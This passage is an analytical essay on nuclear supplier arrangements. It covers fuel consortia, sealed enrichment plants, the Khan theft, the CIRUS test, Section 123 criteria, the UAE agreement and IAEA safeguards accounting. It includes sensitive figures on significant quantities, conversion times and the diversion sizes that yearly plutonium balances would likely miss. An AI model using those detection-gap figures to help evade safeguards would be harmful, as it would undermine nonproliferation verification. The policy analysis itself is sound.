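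The arrangement worked very well for the supplier. When a hostile government replaced a friendly one, France had no centrifuge, drawing or trained engineer to recover. But because such a stake gives a partner no technology, it is hard to persuade a distrustful government to accept one. Partners without access to the technology also struggle to judge the company's decisions, such as whether to invest in a new process.

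Russia has run a similar scheme at Angarsk since 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia joined for a share of the profits but not the technology, and promised not to develop enrichment on their own soil. Before 2007, Russia offered Iran a joint enrichment venture on Russian territory, and in May 2025 American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional consortium. Neither offer persuaded Iran to give up its own centrifuges.

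### A sealed plant in the recipient's country

A black-box transfer gives the recipient a working enrichment plant on its own territory but keeps the recipient's staff away from the technology inside. This is possible because centrifuges need little or no maintenance, so technicians can feed in uranium and collect the product without opening the machines. The recipient gets a competitive plant at once, without decades of research. Sealing the plant should also prevent the recipient from learning how to build a second one in secret, which is the supplier's main reason for doing it.

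The plant has to be large to be worth buying. Experts at Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, told Habib and colleagues that its plants made no economic sense unless they were big enough to supply about ten large reactors. In 2005 only seven countries had that much reactor capacity running on enriched uranium, and all but South Korea and Ukraine could already enrich uranium themselves.

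The best-documented sealed plants use centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and the French company Orano (formerly Areva) own equally. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, and its owners run plants with them. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013), ETC owns and controls all the classified know-how that Urenco's plants depend on.

Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France set the rules for this in the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005, when France wanted centrifuges to replace its old plant. Under the treaty, published in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning shares in ETC gives nobody a right to see classified information. To see most of it, a person needs clearance from a national security agency, a work-related reason and, unless the four governments agree otherwise, citizenship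 of one of the four countries. A visitor to a restricted area also needs written accreditation stating what they may see and for how long. Plants in France must stay under IAEA safeguards. All four governments must agree before any of the technology leaves their territories.

The United States, usually a supplier, is a recipient here. Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, operates under an agreement from 1992. The five governments signed another in 2011 to cover any further plants (UK Government, *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations*, 2012). In it, the United States promises to use the technology only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes" and to send it only to the country it came from.

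Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, and Patrick Clawson write in the Washington Institute's paper that Americans have no access to the technology in the New Mexico plant. The 2011 terms are looser. They let cleared Americans see classified information with official approval, and they route such information through the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants. A regulator needs some knowledge of a plant to license it, so any host that does its own licensing will probably learn something about what is inside.

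The larger danger is that the host takes the plant. It could send the foreign staff home, remove the IAEA's equipment and start making bomb material. Habib and colleagues judged that this might take very little time. They took some comfort in the fact that everybody would know what the host intended, but that helps only if other governments can act fast enough. The supplier could refuse to send new machines or specialists. But the supplier can seal the plant because the machines run for years without attention, so the host could also manage without the supplier for a while. It could also take some centrifuges apart and study them.

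Nephew and Clawson therefore advise negotiators with Iran to assume that the host may one day seize any plant on its soil, whoever runs it at the start. They add that foreign staff would be poor protection, since the host could hold them hostage. It seems right for any supplier to plan for seizure. The known foreign buyers of sealed plants are the United States, France and China, whose plant Russia built in the 1990s. Their record is only partly reassuring, because all three already had nuclear weapons and so had little to gain by seizing a plant. The proposed plant in Saudi Arabia would be the first sealed plant in a country that might be tempted to seize it.

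### Partners who share the technology

Urenco itself began as a different kind of bargain, in which each country contributed knowledge and got a plant. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and the company followed in 1971. By the end of 2012 Urenco had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market, and two of the three partners have never had nuclear weapons, which arguably makes it the most successful example of sharing this technology.

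Each partner can count on fuel because it owns part of the business and hosts some of the machines. Each would also find it harder to misuse a plant that has the others' people and money in it. The treaty bars the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives and requires safeguards on its plants. It also bars the governments from using centrifuges commercially on their own.

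A British request in 2026 tested the limits of those promises. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making it in 1962 and has since obtained it from the United States, which stopped making it in 1992. On 29 June, Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restart production of reactor fuel for defence. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds that neither treaty prohibits this. Almelo forbids the joint company to make material for explosives, but that doesn't include submarine fuel, and the treaty doesn't cover a separate, non-commercial plant that a nuclear-weapon state builds for itself.

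The partners could still try to stop the project by telling their representatives at ETC to vote against supplying the centrifuges. The Dutch government has instead told its parliament that Urenco must cooperate and that the plan contributes to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement when the Panel wrote. Britain already has nuclear weapons, so its plan does not create a new nuclear-armed state. But it does show how much less control partners have over shared knowledge than over a joint plant, because British engineers would still know how the centrifuges work even if the partners voted against delivering more of them.

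### Designs and training

A supplier can also transfer all the know-how by providing the designs, the training and help with building the first plant. West Germany agreed to something close to this in the 1970s, when it offered Brazil a jet-nozzle method of enrichment. A recipient can repair, copy and improve its plants by itself, and it saves a great deal of time and money. The US Department of Energy spent nearly $3 billion over two decades developing its centrifuges, according to Habib and colleagues, and Japan's home-grown plant produced enriched uranium at twice the market price.

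The clearest evidence of what happens when such knowledge escapes is the theft of centrifuge designs by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for an engineering firm contracted to Urenco. He had access through his job, which included translating technical documents. He took the designs back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme.

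Several governments missed chances to stop Khan. The Dutch may have had the best one in 1975, when they suspected him of spying, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. American intelligence analysts expected Pakistan to pursue plutonium and, by some accounts, doubted that it could manage centrifuges. The programme was discovered only in 1978, through a pattern of odd purchases that British customs officials had noticed. The British moved too late to block the sale of a key electrical component, and the Pakistanis soon learned to make it themselves. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan, having recognised that export controls alone would not stop the project.

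Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, Iran began its centrifuge effort with know-how from Pakistan. Iranian engineers later developed more powerful machines of their own. In June 2025, and again in February and March 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment sites. The attacks could destroy centrifuges descended from a Dutch design, but they could not remove the knowledge Iranian engineers had gained in more than twenty years of building them.

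A supplier cannot recall this kind of knowledge because it cannot count the copies. When someone copies a drawing, the original stays in the file, and the owner may notice nothing. Each new holder can then teach others who never made any promise. A treaty cannot bind a thief or his customers, but the Treaty of Cardiff does bind governments that receive the secrets. A government that learns of a leak, or has good reason to suspect one, must promptly tell the others, and a government that leaves the treaty must keep protecting the secrets.

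Khan's theft is poor evidence about whether a recipient under contract would keep its word, because Pakistan had made no pledge to Urenco's governments and they had never agreed to supply it. The theft is better evidence about the risk from contractors and employees, since each additional person who understands the machines could leak what they know. Pakistan also acquired more than drawings, since it had Khan himself and could buy parts abroad.

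The table lists the options from the easiest for a supplier to withdraw to the hardest.

| Option | What the supplier transfers | What it can take back | What can leak | What the recipient still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel with take-back (Bushehr) | Fuel and help with running a reactor | Future deliveries; used fuel only if the recipient ships it | Plutonium, if the recipient keeps the used fuel and can reprocess it | New fuel every year or two |
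| Share in a plant abroad (Eurodif) | A right to buy fuel and a financial stake | The fuel, though it may have to repay the money | Very little | The host country's willingness to deliver |
| Sealed plant in the recipient's country (ETC centrifuges in the United States) | A working plant, without its inner technology | Specialists and new machines; the plant itself only if the host cooperates | Enriched uranium and, after a seizure, the design of the machines | The supplier, for replacement machines and expertise |
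| Jointly developed technology (Urenco) | Designs and skills, among the partners | Votes for new machines, but not the knowledge | Designs, through employees and contractors | The partners' consent within the joint company |
| Full transfer of designs and training | The ability to build more plants | Only later help and parts | Everything, including to other countries | Raw uranium and, at first, imported parts |

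## Writing the pledge and its conditions

After a supplier delivers a reactor or a plant, the supplier's control over it depends largely on the wording of the agreement. Much of the wording in use today goes back to one research reactor that Canada gave India in the 1950s in return for a short promise of peaceful use.

### CIRUS and the test of 1974

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor of the same type as its own NRX under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme. According to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and making the reactor and trained the operators, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

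The reactor, which became known as CIRUS, ran on natural uranium, so it needed heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen) to keep the chain reaction going. The United States sold India about 21 tons. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, record a price of $28 a pound for the second batch and a finding that the sale was "in the interest of the national security". India promised to use the water to research and use atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

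Neither supplier asked for IAEA safeguards, since the agency did not exist yet, and neither promise settled whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. American and Soviet engineers of the period hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, so leaving that question open was less careless than it looks now. Article V of the NPT later promised other members a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. India stayed out of the treaty. One of its objections was that the limits on peaceful explosions were one-sided, according to *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA.

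Both suppliers had years of warning. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors visiting the reactor found data suggesting that India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to declassified files reported by Firstpost, an Indian news site. Canadian officials later told American diplomats that figures on plutonium production had stopped coming in about 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau and others had then warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to a cable described in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In October 1970 the State Department told India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements. India disagreed and insisted on using the technology for "any peaceful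 purposes", including explosions, as other papers from the National Security Archive show.

These warnings put the suppliers' view on record, but they did not amend the agreements. Once both sides have signed, either can state its interpretation of the text, and the other is free to disagree.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India now admits that it tested a weapon design. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent that day, compared the American and Indian readings of the heavy-water promise. It found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements, which had said only that studies were under way. The test broke the promise as India's suppliers understood it, but not under the interpretation India had stated beforehand.

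Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. *Permit cancelled* (The Press, 1975) reports that Indira Gandhi told the Indian parliament Canada had cancelled a permit to export nuclear equipment. Canada also recalled its staff from another Indian reactor, according to Firstpost. The Soviet Union then supplied fuel and equipment, which reduced the effect of Canada's withdrawal. CIRUS kept running until 2010.

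The United States did much less. The State Department said that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so nobody could prove whose water had helped make the plutonium. It admitted that CIRUS had held only American water when it started up. Milhollin (1987), in *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, calculated that a reactor like CIRUS loses about 0.3% of its heavy water a year. Unless India had deliberately removed the American water, about 95% of the stock was still American after 23 years. The United States therefore had a good case for holding India to peaceful use of most of the plutonium, but it had never insisted on a system for tracking the water.

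### Common terms among suppliers

Canada's experience with the Soviet Union showed the limits of one supplier acting alone. The NPT already required safeguards on nuclear exports but did not list the equipment this covered. From 1971 a group of exporters met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a "trigger list" of items that members would sell only under safeguards. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) recounts that the group agreed on the list in 1972 but did not publish it until August 1974, three months after the Indian test. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and took no part.

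After the test, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, ordered a review of American policy. The review led to confidential meetings in London between seven suppliers, this time including France, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany joined reluctantly. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of reactor exports to non-communist countries rose from 5.5% to 18%, and West Germany's rose from 7.5% to 20%. Both suspected that American concern about weapons would cost them business, and their plans to sell sensitive plants to Pakistan and Brazil led to long quarrels with Washington. The United States had also given its customers a reason to look elsewhere in July 1974, when it stopped signing new long-term contracts for enriched uranium.

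The group published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell items on their list only if the recipient explicitly ruled out any nuclear explosive device and accepted safeguards. They also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The NPT had used the phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" since 1968, but only the treaty's members had accepted it. The suppliers could now make the same ban a condition of sale to countries outside the treaty, such as India.

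### The 1978 Act and the fuel for Tarapur

Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which set stricter terms for new agreements and changed the rules for exports under old ones. After a grace period that ended in 1980, a non-nuclear-weapon state could receive American reactor fuel only if all its nuclear facilities were under IAEA safeguards.

This affected two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. They ran on American fuel under a 30-year agreement from 1963, and unlike CIRUS they were open to inspection. India refused to put its other facilities under safeguards. It warned that a halt in supply would breach the agreement and release India from both the safeguards and the peaceful-use pledge. Milhollin thought India was probably bluffing, but neither government wanted to test the threat. In 1982 they arranged for France to supply the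 fuel instead, and the first French shipment arrived in May 1983.

The United States kept its rights over Tarapur's plutonium. Milhollin argued that France was therefore only delivering on America's behalf, and that the United States seemed to be breaking its own new law by continuing to cooperate with India.

India had some reason to complain, since the United States had changed the terms partway through a 30-year agreement because of India's activities at other sites. The American position also had a sound basis, because fuel for an inspected reactor can free a country's own uranium and engineers for uninspected ones. Still, a recipient that knows this history will want assurance that a later law cannot stop its fuel, and a supplier that wants strict conditions should write them into the original agreement.

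The two governments also disagreed about what would happen when the agreement expired in 1993. India said all its duties would end, while the State Department said the safeguards and the pledge would continue. The agreement stated only that it would "remain in force" for thirty years. Milhollin estimated that India's reading would have left it with about 1,800 kg of unrestricted plutonium, enough for 225 bombs. He thought this reading absurd, because plutonium from the last few years' fuel would never have come under safeguards. He took the thirty years to limit only the promise to supply fuel. India signed a new agreement with the IAEA in 1994 that kept inspectors at Tarapur, so no one had to settle the legal question.

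### The nine criteria of Section 123

According to Nephew's *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2020), the 1954 version of Section 123 required little more than a description of the cooperation and promises about safeguards, military use and retransfer. The 1978 Act replaced these requirements with nine criteria, listed in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. A few apply only to non-nuclear-weapon states.

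1. The recipient guarantees safeguards on whatever the United States supplies, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, for as long as these remain under its control. This holds even if the agreement ends, which settles the question left open at Tarapur. The host could still turn inspectors away, but everyone would know at once.

2. A non-nuclear-weapon state must keep all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards as a condition of continued supply. This rules out another CIRUS, an uninspected reactor in a country that also has inspected ones. It is the easiest of the nine to enforce, because the United States only has to stop shipping. The threat is weaker if the recipient can buy elsewhere.

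3. The recipient may not use supplied items, or material produced with them, for "any nuclear explosive device", for research on one, or for any other military purpose. This removes India's argument about peaceful explosions. A test would be hard to hide or explain away, but research on a weapon design is much harder to detect.

4. The United States may require the return of what it supplied, and of material produced with it, if a non-nuclear-weapon state explodes a nuclear device or "terminates or abrogates" its IAEA safeguards agreement. This provides a remedy for a case like India's. It does not cover a state that cheats its inspectors while claiming to honour the safeguards agreement.

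5. The recipient needs US consent before it passes supplied material, reactors or secret data to anyone else. The 1954 law already had a looser version. The rule is meant to stop a recipient from becoming a supplier on easier terms. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, so the rule works fairly well for fuel. It is close to unenforceable for knowledge.

6. The recipient must protect nuclear material with adequate physical security. The danger here is theft or sabotage by outsiders, not cheating by the government. "Adequate" is vague, but American officials can judge the protection before they approve a shipment. For transfers of more than 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium enriched above 20%, the Energy Department must first consult the Defense Department, according to Kerr and Nikitin.

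7. The recipient needs prior US approval to enrich or reprocess supplied material, or material produced in a supplied reactor. It also needs approval to alter the form of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel. India's separation of plutonium from CIRUS fuel shows why a supplier would want this. Compliance is fairly easy to check at a declared and inspected plant, but not at a secret one.

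8. The recipient may store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places that the United States has approved in advance. This stops a stockpile from building up somewhere the supplier knows nothing about. Approval comes before the material arrives, when the supplier's bargaining position is strongest. A government that later decided to break the rule could move a few kilograms in an afternoon.

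9. If the recipient uses sensitive nuclear technology from the United States to build a plant or make nuclear material, all the other conditions apply to the result. This is aimed at copying. India modelled its Madras reactors on a Canadian design supplied for Rajasthan, and called their plutonium unrestricted because its agreement with Canada did not forbid copies. The ninth criterion only partly closes this gap, because US law defines sensitive nuclear technology as non-public information about enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. An ordinary reactor copied from an American one would escape it. It is also the hardest criterion to enforce, since the supplier may have to prove where the design came from.

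The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve it. An agreement that meets them all takes effect after 90 days of review unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the President can veto. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute over an agreement only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and Milhollin saw no reason why India would have accepted it over Tarapur. In practice, these promises go unenforced unless the supplier enforces them.

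### Consent rights

The seventh criterion gives the United States a consent right that lets it intervene before a recipient has separated any plutonium. Early intervention matters because separated plutonium leaves very little time to react. When Milhollin wrote, the IAEA estimated that turning plutonium oxide into bomb parts would take one to three weeks. By one estimate he cited, the agency would need about six months to investigate missing material and report it to governments.

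A recipient that wants to reprocess American-supplied fuel asks for a "subsequent arrangement". The Secretary of Energy must find that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security" and publish that finding at least 15 days before the arrangement takes effect. For reprocessing, the Secretary must also send Congress a report explaining the reasons. If any of several agencies thinks the arrangement might significantly contribute to the spread of weapons, the State Department must first write a formal assessment.

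This makes each approval slow and uncertain, which is useful to the supplier but frustrating for a country with a plant to run. The United States has sometimes given advance consent for a whole programme instead, most notably to Japan. Brookings' legal analysis *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) argues that Congress meant consent rights "to be secured, not given away for the long-term". The law's wording leaves some room for both sides, because it requires "prior approval" but does not say how long before, or for how many shipments.

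To use its consent rights, a supplier must know which material they cover. Suppliers and recipients therefore keep records of "obligations", which attach to uranium because of where it came from or whose technology enriched it. These obligations bind supplier countries too. The United States uses some civilian power reactors to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of its nuclear weapons. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the Energy Department fuels this work only with uranium that carries no foreign peaceful-use obligation. That rules out fuel from Urenco's plant in New Mexico, because the plant's enrichment technology carries such an obligation. Such records would have made it much harder for the State Department to claim ignorance about the heavy water in CIRUS.

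A consent right is limited in the same way, because it covers only American material and material made with American equipment. A country that bought an American reactor could still build an enrichment plant with non-American technology and feed it with its own uranium without US permission.

### Has anyone used the right of return?

As far as the public record shows, the United States has never demanded its supplies back under the fourth criterion. It has had little occasion to, because no country bound by that clause appears to have tested a device or renounced its safeguards agreement since 1978. India tested again in 1998, but the Tarapur agreement had already expired.

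The older Tarapur agreement also included a right of return, and Milhollin's account explains why a supplier might hesitate to use it. Nobody can dismantle a power reactor that has been running for years and ship it home. Even the used fuel would have taken many years to move, because there were too few shipping casks and the railway to Bombay had limited capacity. The United States had also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and could not take back what they had learned.

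The right to reclaim supplied items is more useful when they are easy to move and the recipient cannot do without them. Milhollin thought that if Canada and the Soviet Union reclaimed their heavy water, most of India's reactors would have to shut down. Here too, the recipient would have to cooperate, or the supplier would have to put enough pressure on it in other ways.

A supplier may find it easier to call in a loan than to reclaim a reactor, because it can demand repayment without sending anyone to remove equipment. The United States had lent India $80 million to build Tarapur, and in 1987 India still owed $45.8 million. A breach of the nuclear agreement would have made that sum due at once. If India had failed to pay, it would also have defaulted on its other American aid loans, on which it owed about $2.4 billion. Milhollin doubted, though, that Washington would risk the quarrel.

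The right of return is therefore mainly a warning and a legal claim. It lets the recipient know in advance what the supplier will regard as ending the bargain, and makes it awkward for a third country to buy the disputed goods.

### The 2011 rule for enrichment and reprocessing

A bilateral agreement cannot stop a customer from buying a sensitive plant elsewhere, so exporters also need a common rule. For more than thirty years the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked its members only to show restraint when selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but in 2011 it adopted specific criteria. The recipient should be a party to the NPT and in good standing with the IAEA. For enrichment, suppliers should also seek conditions that prevent the recipient from copying the plant, which in practice favours a black-box transfer.

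The most disputed criterion concerns the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to look for undeclared nuclear work. Under the rule, quoted by the Arms Control Association (2026), a supplier should authorise such a sale only if the recipient has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", is implementing suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement for accounting for nuclear material.

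That alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint accounting system and are the only countries with active 123 agreements not to have signed an Additional Protocol. The wording is loose enough that other governments could try to use the alternative too, although the IAEA's board would have to approve the arrangement. Like the rest of the guidelines, the rule is not binding, but a member that ignores it gives other members an excuse to do the same.

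American law is not much firmer. Since 2020, the President has had to send Congress a report justifying any new 123 agreement with a country that does not implement an Additional Protocol. The President must then wait 90 days before submitting the assessment that Congress needs for its review. This requirement delays the agreement but does not prevent it.

### The gold standard

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted much stricter terms in the 123 agreement it signed with the United States in May 2009. It promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, whoever supplied the technology or the uranium. It also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license nuclear exports under the agreement. The UAE did so in December 2010. If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied.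 The United States could therefore act in response to a fuel plant, probably years before any nuclear test. In 2010 a State Department spokesman, P. J. Crowley, called the agreement "the gold standard", and the name is still used.

The UAE had already announced in 2008 that it would do without both technologies. The agreement made that policy binding, so it is weak evidence that Washington could get the same promise from a reluctant government.

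In return, the UAE got a minute attached to the agreement, which provides that its terms shall be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, which was supposed to be the model. The United States promises only to consult, and the clause does not lift the ban automatically.

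Some members of Congress have wanted to require the UAE's terms in all future agreements. The American Nuclear Society's *Congressional debate over terms of future 123 agreements* describes a House bill, H.R. 1280, that would essentially have done this. It passed the Foreign Affairs Committee but never became law.

The best argument for a universal rule is that consent rights don't cover a plant built with other people's technology and uranium, and only a ban does. A ban is also simple to apply. Under an ordinary agreement, officials may have to argue about why a country is enriching and how far it intends to go, whereas under the UAE's terms any enrichment plant is a breach. And if everyone gets the same terms, no partner can complain of being singled out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative treats the choice between a consistent standard and case-by-case terms as central to the debate. The United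 States weakened its claim to consistency when it obtained an exemption for India in 2008.

The first objection to the bill is that some customers would refuse its terms. The American Nuclear Society warned that the bill would shut American companies out of much of the developing world's market. Officials have also made a related argument about security. Daniel Poneman, then Deputy Secretary of Energy, told the Senate in 2014 that having more 123 agreements strengthens controls on nuclear trade. Aftergood (2015), in *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation*, found this too simple, because such agreements also transfer technology, with effects that nobody can fully foresee. Iran before its revolution was one of the partners whose agreements later lapsed.

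The Congressional Research Service reported in 2014 that no country with comprehensive safeguards and a good record with the IAEA had used declared facilities to make material for weapons. This finding is reassuring about declared plants, but it doesn't cover secret sites or countries that have left the NPT.

Nephew opposes making the ban a general requirement, partly because a government can always go back on its promise. He would rather give inspectors better access and sanction any country that pursues enrichment or reprocessing after signing a 123 agreement. But a government can withdraw access too, as Iran did when it stopped implementing its Additional Protocol in 2021. Breaking the ban may even give more warning than withdrawing access, at least if the country builds its plant in the open, because construction takes years and inspectors can lose their access overnight.

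Nephew also argues, and this is harder to answer, that these conditions add to the American reactor industry's difficulties and may in the long run harm American efforts against the spread of weapons, though he doesn't blame them for the decline of American reactor exports. He reports that supporters of the conditions reply that softer American terms in the past did not keep civilian help out of weapons programmes, and that buyers care more about financing than about conditions. If they are right about financing, dropping the ban would win few extra sales.

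The Obama administration decided in December 2013 to treat each country individually. Its 2014 agreement with Vietnam does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. In the preamble, Vietnam states that it intends to rely on the international market for fuel, and the binding text requires US consent only for enriching or reprocessing material covered by the agreement.

A universal ban on making nuclear fuel was never realistic, because Japan and several European partners already had enrichment or reprocessing plants when the UAE signed. A ban makes most sense for a country that is building its first few reactors and has no commercial need to make its own fuel. If such a country refuses, the supplier has to decide whether an agreement with consent rights is better than none. It often will be, if the recipient accepts the Additional Protocol. With 146 of these protocols in force by September 2026,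 a supplier that insists on one is asking for what most governments have already accepted, whereas very few have accepted a permanent ban on making fuel.

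## Checking the pledge: what inspectors can and cannot detect

Even with a well-written agreement, a supplier has to check whether the recipient is keeping it. The IAEA does most of this checking, and its safeguards are largely auditing. The recipient keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. This works very well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for liquids and powders, which have to be measured. Auditing alone can't reveal material that a government left out of its accounts.

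### From declaration to the Board

The IAEA describes its methods in a safeguards glossary. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the main steps are these:

1. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also describes the design of each plant, if possible well before any material arrives, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and what to watch.

2. The IAEA uses the design information to divide the plant into accounting areas. The operator keeps a running balance for each area, adding what comes in and subtracting what goes out. Usually once a year, it takes stock of what is really there.

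3. The operator weighs, samples and analyses the material, and the IAEA repeats some of these measurements. Inspectors can check the contents of a closed container by its radiation, and they send samples to the IAEA's own laboratories for more exact analysis.

4. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment and install cameras, which record what happens while they are away.

5. On each visit, inspectors examine the books, test a selection of items, check the seals and recordings, and confirm that the plant still matches its declared design. Their colleagues also compare the exports one country reports with the imports another reports.

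6. Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards and reports it to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but any serious penalty is up to governments.

The IAEA does all this with a fairly small staff. In 2025, its inspectors spent a little over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities and other places, about ten days for each. These figures come from *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News about a briefing that IAEA head Rafael Grossi gave the Security Council in October 2026.

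### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It also estimates the "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. This estimate assumes that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made all the other parts.

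The timeliness goals in the last column are the IAEA's traditional targets for detecting the sudden removal of one significant quantity. The agency may accept longer times in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for most other forms | One month |
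| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

About 250,000 significant quantities are under safeguards worldwide, according to Grossi's briefing. Much of safeguards work is deciding which of them need monthly visits.

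### Material unaccounted for

The central figure in the accounts is material unaccounted for, often shortened to MUF. It is the difference between the amount in the books and the amount that the operator finds at stocktaking:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and finds 108 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. If the plant handles only whole fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. A plant that handles powder, gas or liquid rarely gets exactly zero, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

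In a large plant, a small percentage error becomes a large amount of plutonium. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant to achieve an uncertainty of about 1% in its plutonium balance. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 1% is a standard deviation, so even an honest operator would show an apparent loss of more than 80 kg in about one year out of six. Inspectors who raised the alarm every time would soon lose credibility. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, they would have to set the alarm threshold at about 130 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion through the yearly balance only if it reached about 260 kg.

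In *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), the environmental group Greenpeace made a similar complaint about a plant of this size that Japan was building at Rokkasho, arguing that the IAEA would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms a year. This is correct for the yearly balance, but whether it is correct for the whole system depends on what else inspectors use.

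### The 206 kg at Tokai

The best-known example of such a gap comes from Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977 after difficult talks with the United States. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had separated 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was about 3% of the expected total. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the shortfall was enough for 25 bombs, which matches the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb.

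*Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that the science ministry had explained 147 kg of the shortfall by April. The ministry found that 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed during storage, and 12 kg had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. That left 59 kg unexplained, which is still more than seven significant quantities but less than 1% of the plutonium expected over 25 years. The ministry said part of the difficulty was estimating how much plutonium the reactors had made.

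The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the waste. By 1998 its results differed from the operator's, which led to better measurements. The IAEA's own sampling exposed the mistake, but the plant had been running for 19 years before the sampling agreement, and the public heard about the gap only in 2003.

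Other cases also had ordinary explanations. In 1994 Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust in sealed handling boxes on a fuel production line at Tokai (WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994). At Sellafield in Britain, the operator could not account for nearly 30 kg, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority called this an accounting matter within international standards (Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*). Records can also show a surplus, as Tokai's did in 2005 with a gain of 0.6 kg (CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*).

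None of this suggests that Japan was cheating. But if it takes years to explain a gap in a country that cooperates fully, inspectors could find it very hard to tell whether a gap is due to diversion in a country that does not.

### Seals, cameras and more frequent accounts

Containment and surveillance help because they don't depend on weighing anything. If plutonium can leave a store only through one door, a seal and a camera on that door can show that nobody took any out, however uncertain the accounts are. They also save work, because inspectors don't have to measure a sealed container again. But if a seal breaks or a camera fails, nobody can reconstruct what happened during the gap, and inspectors have to measure everything again, with all the uncertainty this brings.

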